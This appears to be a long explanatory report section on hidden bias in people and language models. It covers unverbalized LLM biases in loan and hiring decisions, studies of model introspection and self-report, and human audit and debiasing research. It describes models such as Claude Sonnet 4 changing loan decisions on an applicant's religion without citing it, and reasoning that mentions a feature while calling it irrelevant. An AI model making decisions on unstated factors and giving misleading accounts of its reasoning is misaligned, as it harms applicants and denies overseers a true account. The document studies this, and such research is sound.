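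To check the method, they gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain features without mentioning them. The method found 34 of 40 such biases and identified the right direction each time. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that they had told the model to state openly.

### One sentence about religion

In one of the loan cases, Claude Sonnet 4 read two versions of an application from Miguel Garcia that differed only in a sentence about his religion. It rejected one version, treating his debts relative to his income as an insurmountable problem, but approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It never gave religion as a reason. People did something similar when they changed the requirements for a police chief to suit the candidate they preferred.

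A single pair is weak evidence, because a borderline application might go either way. Over 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the sentence named a minority religion, or about 93 extra approvals. The probability of such an imbalance by chance was less than one in a million. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed, below the 30 per cent limit.

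That figure may overstate how often the model left out religion when it mattered. The published probability implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Suppose the 130 were borderline cases that flipped by chance. About 130 of the 220 would then have flipped by chance too, and religion would have decided only about 90 of the 350. A model that cited religion every time it mattered, and never otherwise, would still have cited it in only 26 per cent of the flips, and so would have counted as hiding a bias. The observed rate of 12.4 per cent is less than half of that, so the model probably did leave religion out of many decisions that depended on it, but we can't conclude that it did so in 87.6 per cent of them.

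### Why many features did not qualify

Arcuschin and colleagues chose 30 per cent instead of zero because the model that checks the reasoning makes mistakes. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 sampled answers, and in most of the others it flagged a citation that the readers didn't find. Under a limit of zero, a single false detection would disqualify a real unverbalized bias. Models tended to cite a feature either often or hardly ever, so the exact limit matters less than it might seem.

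Most of the suggested features did not reach the final list. The quality check in step 2 removed 42 per cent of them. Others had an effect too weak to detect, and many were excluded because the model openly cited them. In hiring, for example, models often discussed how far away a candidate lived. On the loan task, the citation checks removed 97 per cent of the features suggested for QwQ-32B. A feature missing from the final list may therefore still have affected decisions.

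The citation check can miss a bias when a model mentions a feature but denies that it matters. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed one race-related feature in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. It sometimes noted an applicant's background and then called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts this as citing the feature, so it would not detect an unverbalized bias even if the background had influenced the model's decision. In that case, the model's reasoning would contain a false denial, like those of the students in the halo experiment who insisted that liking the teacher had not affected their ratings.

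### Preferences that models can describe

A model that doesn't mention religion might still have been able to answer a direct question about it. Betley and colleagues (2025) tested what models can report by training them to behave in a particular way and then asking them about it. In one experiment, they trained models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The examples never described the choices as risky, but the trained models described themselves as risk-seeking.

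Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with a very small add-on to a single layer of the model. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and counted the answers that matched the training. All of the risk-trained model's answers matched, as did 85 per cent of those from a model trained to write insecure code. In a harder experiment, they trained a model to steer a conversation so that the other person said "ring" or "spring". About 60 per cent of its answers about that goal were right.

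Pushing the model's activations in a single direction produced nearly the same self-descriptions without the add-on. The directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other hardly worked. This suggests that the models learned separate facts about themselves rather than a general ability to observe their own behaviour. A push towards risk might make a model both choose the gamble and say "risk" when asked, without either response depending on the other.

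Plunkett and colleagues set a more demanding task, modelled on the studies of how people choose homes. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 example choices per character, but never saw the weights. The researchers then used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights.

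| Weights the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations between the trained models' reports and the weights that drove their choices. Common sense can't explain the second row, because the weights were random, so a character was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those choices were not in the same conversation. Practice even improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

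Plunkett and colleagues point out that these results approach the 0.80 found in people. But the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, whereas the models' figure pools the features of all 100 characters. Getting the direction of each preference right can also produce a high correlation. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to +100, reports that gave every direction correctly but no information about strength would score 0.87. Similar reports with only 81 per cent of the directions right would score 0.54. The correlations alone therefore don't show how accurately the models reported the strength of their preferences.

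As in the human studies, the researchers asked only about features that are acceptable to mention. A model could accurately report how much weight it gives those features and still not mention that an applicant's religion swayed it.

### An accurate report can have the wrong cause

Suppose developers train a model on hiring decisions that favour Spanish speakers, and it later correctly reports that it prefers them. The preference might have caused the report, or the training might have separately taught the model to choose Spanish speakers and to report that it does. Removing only the preference would change the report in the first case but not in the second.

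*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* uses the term "causal bypassing" for an accurate report that doesn't depend on the state it describes. Betley and colleagues had raised this possibility about their own results, where the behaviour and the report could be "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models were introspecting.

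Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a self-report is introspective only if the internal state it describes causes the report. They prompted a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. This description was probably an imitation of how human writers describe their work.

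They were more impressed when a model correctly said that its temperature, which controls how random its output is, was low. The setting did cause the answer, but only by making the text the model had already written predictable and consistent. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model given the same text can work out the temperature just as well. It contrasts this with hunger, which you can feel directly but other people have to infer from your behaviour. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore rejects the temperature report as an example of introspection. Similarly, a recruiter who found a bias by reading through old scores would be right about it, but anyone else could have found it the same way.

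The evidence that models have privileged access is mixed. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data. But a model could do this by working out its answer without knowing why it would give that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

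### Changing the model's state and asking about it

Researchers can test whether a model's internal state causes its report by changing the state while keeping the text the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations while it answered a question. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model noticed one. In one trial with capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Even under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time.

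In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that a model might pass this test just by noticing that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they accept that training might teach a model to tell them apart.

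Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple program that used only the words of the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance. The models had probably based their predictions on the text rather than on their own activations.

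Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents facts about its own states, such as "I guessed that answer". A model could fall short of this high standard and still be useful. A loan model that reliably reported when religion had changed its decision would help an auditor, even if the report came from a simple mechanism. But the auditor would need to know that the mechanism worked for religion, and success with injected concepts can't establish that.

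### Looking inside for the connection

Several studies from the second half of 2026 looked for the mechanisms behind these reports. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model to name the place or report no change. Three small models located the injection 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten places. The researchers then replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, which move information between words, with the same heads' outputs from another run. One set of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which place it named. So these reports depend on identifiable parts of the network that respond to the injection.

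Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that the information a model needs to locate a change in its own activations is surprisingly easy to extract. They altered the internal representation of one of nine sentences in the model OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model itself could only guess. The finished model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time. Even before pretraining, when the model's weights were still random, the classifier scored 37.2 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A large artificial change evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network, but a slight preference for one religion may leave nothing so obvious.

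*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, is the most relevant study for bias because it examined reports about preferences. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on the characters' choices but never trained it to report weights. After 1,000 steps, the model acted on the intended preferences but could barely describe them. Its choices correlated with those preferences at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

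During the later training, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the model that produce reports could not have used it otherwise. In support of this, a smaller model reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

They then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that made similar choices but reported inaccurately. For each model, they measured which parts of a small add-on mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of measurements was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This is some of the best evidence so far that accurate reports can come from the same source as the choices they describe.

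The two groups overlapped, however, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. Some accurate models had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a mechanism unrelated to its choices. The preferences were simple and artificial, and the reports covered only the five features in each choice.

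Another approach is to translate a model's activations into English instead of questioning the model. In a natural language autoencoder, one adapted copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pick out the right state and still be wrong about what that state does. Similarly, directions to "the doctor's house" can lead to the right door years after the doctor has moved away. A description that mentioned religion would therefore be a reason to test whether religion affected the decision, but would not prove that it had.

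### People and models compared

| Kind of awareness | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Often mistaken, as when players of the sharing game thought the favoured group had shared more | Hardly tested |
| Content | Can usually predict the pattern of their IAT results, but not how strong their reactions are compared with other people's | Can often describe a tendency that researchers have trained into them, such as taking risks |
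| Impact | Can report the weight of acceptable reasons, but often miss or deny trivial and improper ones | Can report trained weights moderately well, but often leave hints and personal details out of their reasoning |

Source awareness is the largest gap in the research on models. Some of the questions about learned behaviour began with a statement that researchers had trained the model to behave in a particular way. A correct answer to such a question shows that the model could name the tendency, but not that it could identify where the tendency came from.

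The entries for impact awareness are similar but are based on different evidence. The students in the halo experiment denied an influence when asked about it, but nobody asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether religion had affected its loan decisions. For both models and people, not mentioning a feature is weaker evidence of unawareness than denying its effect.

Like the recruiter, the model judged each application without seeing the other version. A recruiter can look back over years of decisions for a pattern, but a model normally starts each conversation with no record of its earlier ones.

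## What reveals or reduces a bias its holder does not see?

A recruiter who reads one application at a time can't tell how a different name would have changed the score, but an outsider can find out by sending the same application under both names. Such experiments reliably reveal bias across many decisions. Ways to reduce bias are less certain. Telling people about their bias may have worked in one well-known case, while the effects of brief attempts to change people's associations have not lasted. Hiding the feature that prompts the bias, such as the name, or settling the criteria before seeing any candidates can work even if people never learn that they are biased.

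Most of this research measured whether a bias existed or shrank. It seldom measured whether the people concerned had source, content or impact awareness.

### Sending both versions

The economists Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), ran the largest test of this kind. Their experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose 108 large companies and looked for up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different US county.
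2. They sent most vacancies eight invented applications, in four pairs. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
3. They assigned work history, education, age and other details at random, so that on average the two groups differed only in their names.
4. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

Employers contacted about 25 per cent of applicants with White names and 23 per cent of those with Black names. After adjusting for other details, the researchers estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the contact rate for Black names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier CV experiment, the contact rate was 50 per cent higher for White names, but employers contacted a much smaller share of applicants overall, so a gap of a few percentage points made a larger proportional difference.

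Names also signal social class, so Kline and colleagues checked whether individual first names mattered among applicants of the same race and sex. They found no clear sign that they did, which suggests that employers were mainly responding to race.

No recruiter could have noticed a gap this small from ordinary experience. With about 24 per cent of applicants getting a reply, the formula used earlier for a recruiter's own records gives:

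n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.24 × (1 − 0.24) / 0.021² ≈ 6,500

A recruiter would need about 6,500 decisions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, while Kline and colleagues had almost 42,000 per group.

The racial gap also varied widely between companies. Its standard deviation was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the most biased fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method expected to misidentify at most about one of them.

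The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but its standard deviation across companies was 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that sex made no difference.

### What an audit cannot show

An audit doesn't show why an employer didn't call an applicant back. One manager may have rejected Black applicants on purpose, another may have relied on a stereotype about how well they would work, and a third may have sincerely believed that only experience counted. Kline and colleagues accept that the patterns could come from official hiring practices or from the implicit biases of staff. They didn't ask the people making the decisions for their reasons, so the experiment provides no evidence about impact awareness.

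Whether a manager could detect the bias in their own decisions depends partly on how it was spread across jobs. The researchers estimate that at least 7 per cent of the vacancies discriminated against Black names. If only 7 per cent did and the rest treated everyone equally, the overall gap of 2.1 points would mean an average gap of 2.1 / 0.07 = 30 points at the biased vacancies. About 30 decisions per group would usually reveal a gap that large, so a manager who kept records could find it. If every vacancy discriminated slightly, hardly any manager could. The researchers could not measure the gap at any single vacancy because each received at most eight of their applications.

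The audit also stopped at the first contact and covered only entry-level jobs at very large companies. Paired tests of language models give similar evidence, but a tester can give the same model thousands of pairs and read its stated reasons.

### The basketball referees

Researchers can sometimes find a bias in existing records instead of inventing applicants. Price and Wolfers did this with professional basketball in the United States, where three referees decide in a split second whether a player has committed a foul. Black and White players tend to play different roles, so a difference in their fouls would not by itself show bias. Price and Wolfers therefore tested whether that difference changed with the race of the referees, and found that it did in the seasons from 1991 to 2002.

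Newspapers and television covered the finding heavily in May 2007. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compared the four seasons before the publicity with the four after it. The table gives average fouls per 48 minutes of play, the length of a game.

| Seasons | Referees | White players | Black players | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | None White | 5.13 | 4.40 | 0.73 |
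| 2003–2006 | All White | 4.67 | 4.23 | 0.44 |
| 2007–2010 | None White | 4.53 | 4.05 | 0.48 |
| 2007–2010 | All White | 4.44 | 3.97 | 0.47 |

Before the publicity, the difference in fouls between White and Black players depended on the referees' race, but afterwards it hardly did. Allowing for differences among individual players and referees, Pope and colleagues estimate that players received 0.182 extra fouls from referees of another race in the original seasons, about 4 per cent of the average. The estimate was 0.230 for 2003–2006 and almost exactly zero for 2007–2010.

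The evidence that the bias existed is stronger than the evidence that it disappeared. The bias appeared in two separate sets of seasons, so the first result was probably not a fluke. The 95 per cent interval for the last four seasons runs from about −0.17 to 0.17, so it does not rule out a bias almost as large as the original estimate. The change was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and much of it came from games without a White referee, which were a small part of the sample.

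Pope and colleagues looked for other explanations. The 11 referees who left or cut back had been no more biased than their colleagues, and the 12 new ones were no less biased. The share of games with racially mixed crews did not rise after 2007. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The 2014 version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* concludes that referees most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. The later journal version is more cautious, allowing that players may have adjusted or that the league may have pressured referees. It compares the result to a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because someone is watching.

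Nobody measured what the referees knew. Referees who had read the news would have learned that referees as a group were biased, but they still could not have known which of their own foul calls depended on a player's race. If referees did correct themselves, they did so without that knowledge, which is called impact awareness.

The publicity may also have worked because it was hard to dismiss. The students in the halo experiment seem to have assumed that the effect applied only to other people, but the basketball news was about a few dozen referees who worked together, and millions of viewers had heard it. Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling the referees privately would have had the same effect, so a company that sends its recruiters a confidential report could be less successful.

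Asking people to attend to their own reactions is a gentler way of telling them about a bias. In Hahn and Gawronski's experiments, it made participants more willing to acknowledge a racial bias, which is a form of content awareness, but the results do not establish that anyone then treated people more fairly. A recruiter who admits to reacting coolly to names like Latonya has a reason to check the applicants' scores, but still doesn't know whether to add two points, one or none.

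### Changing the association

Removing the association might seem better, since that would leave nothing to correct. Researchers can insert a racial meaning directly into a language model's activations, but with people they have to rely on experience and instruction. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) compared nine methods in two experiments with 6,321 students, none of whom identified as Black. Vuletich and Payne later used the data from these experiments to compare campuses.

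Students took a race IAT right after the exercise and again a few days later. The table shows how much lower, in standard deviations, their pro-White scores were than those of students who did no exercise.

| What students did | Straight after | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately changed their speed to fake the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Imagined a White attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
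| Planned to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practised the IAT with admired Black people and notorious White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Played a dodgeball game with Black teammates against White cheats | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Imagined surviving a nuclear war with Black friends and White enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Read and wrote in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pressed a key when a Black face came with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 |
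| Saw Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The early effects had almost disappeared by the second session. The largest lasting effect, from planning to think "good", was 0.12, but Lai and colleagues regard it as a probable false positive because they ran so many tests. Students who came back sooner showed no more lasting change than those who came back later, which suggests the effects disappeared within about a day. Students' stated racial preferences did not change reliably at either session.

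Even the immediate effects may not have been changes in association. Lai and colleagues included faking the test as a sham treatment for comparison, and it had a larger immediate effect than any of the real treatments. Several of the real treatments also told students what to think during the test. Those who had played dodgeball, for example, were told to keep "Black = Good" and "White = Bad" in mind. A student could follow that instruction for five minutes without feeling any differently about anyone.

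Associations may still affect the scores, even if other things do too. Byrd, in *What We Can (And Can’t) Infer About Implicit Bias From Debiasing Experiments*, compares ruling them out to learning that something besides calories affects body weight and concluding that calories don't matter.

The results also don't show that lasting change is impossible. Each exercise took up only part of one session, and the students then returned to the same television, conversations and campus. If those surroundings keep prompting the association, as Payne and colleagues think, a short exercise is unlikely to have a lasting effect.

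### Do changed scores change behaviour?

A lower IAT score matters to Latonya only if it leads to fairer treatment. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see whether it does. Nearly two-thirds of the studies concerned relations between groups, and the rest covered other associations, including ones about health.

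The procedures that worked best typically moved scores by less than 0.30 standard deviations, and the true effects may be smaller because disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The effects on behaviour were mostly trivial. In the 63 samples with enough information to test it, Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that the procedures changed behaviour by changing scores.

Behaviour sometimes changed when scores barely did. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but scores by only 0.05.

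A simple calculation helps in judging the missing link. Across the studies, scores and behaviour correlated at just 0.09. Suppose that the scores cause the behaviour and that this accounts for the whole correlation. A procedure that lowers scores by 0.25 standard deviations should then change behaviour by:

0.25 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

Most experiments would miss an effect that small, so associations may still influence behaviour even when no change is visible. But the lack of visible change is good evidence that these procedures do little to change what people do.

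Defenders of implicit measures reply that the true correlation is higher than 0.09, because response-time tests contain a lot of random error and many studies measured behaviour with a single act, such as where someone chose to sit. If error made up half the variation in both measures, the underlying correlation would be 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. The same procedure would then change the underlying behaviour by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still very little. Forscher and colleagues add that error in the implicit test cannot explain why the procedures hardly affected behaviour, since that comparison doesn't involve the test. Error in the measures of behaviour might explain it.

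The studies may also have measured the wrong behaviours. Forscher and colleagues counted any behaviour that seemed to involve the same association as the test, including donations to children in South African or Colombian slums. Someone whose reaction to Black American faces has improved slightly has no obvious reason to change how much they give to those children. Gawronski (2019) argues more generally that there was never a basis for expecting a strong link between implicit bias and behaviour in all circumstances.

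This reply defends the theory but makes it less useful in practice. If the link appears only in certain circumstances, a company can't assume that a course that lowers IAT scores will make its hiring fairer, and would have to measure the hiring itself.

Forscher and colleagues also consider the explanation that these associations are a "scar" left by living where certain concepts are often paired, and that they do little by themselves. They call this explanation incomplete, partly because in experiments with newly formed attitudes, changes on implicit measures can lead to changes in stated opinions. Only 17 of the samples in the meta-analysis used procedures lasting more than one session, so the effect of sustained change on behaviour remains largely untested.

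### Hiding the name

A recruiter who never sees an applicant's name can't be swayed by it, whatever the recruiter believes or feels. In the audit of large employers, names were the only systematic difference between the two groups of applications, so removing them would have eliminated the gap, apart from chance, whichever theory of bias is correct.

Real applications are harder to anonymize because an address, school or club can indicate someone's background. Hiding the name protects applicants only until the interview, when their accent can be heard, but it gets an interview for candidates who would otherwise have been rejected unseen. Similarly, describing someone's prayers brought out stereotypes in some language models that naming the religion did not.

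Hiding a feature also removes any advantage it gave. Hiding applicants' sex would have helped women at some companies in the audit and men at others. It would also have ended the preference for women that Arcuschin and colleagues found in some language models. An employer who wants to help a particular group should therefore find out which group the bias favors before hiding the feature.

Hiding a fact about an applicant keeps it from affecting the score directly, but the reader may then judge the rest of the application less accurately, because some facts would have excused a weakness. For example, a reader who doesn't know that an applicant grew up abroad may treat a clumsy sentence as carelessness.

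### Fixing the criteria first

A recruiter who has to meet the candidates can still decide beforehand what will count. In the earlier example of a man and a woman with opposite strengths, the man won both comparisons because the recruiter changed the weights. If the recruiter instead writes down 60 per cent for experience and 40 for education before opening either file, the candidate with more experience wins. This works even if the recruiter is unaware of favouring the man.

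The argument for using consistent criteria is stronger than the direct evidence that they reduce bias. In one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, the preference for men disappeared when people committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, but the later large replication found a preference for women, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies where the replies came from the same few phone numbers, which suggests centralised hiring. Central offices may apply more consistent rules, but these companies could also differ from the rest in other ways.

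Fixed criteria can themselves favour one group if the recruiter chooses them with a certain kind of person in mind. They also don't prevent biased perception, because a recruiter who decides in advance how much clear speech counts still has to judge how clearly each candidate spoke.
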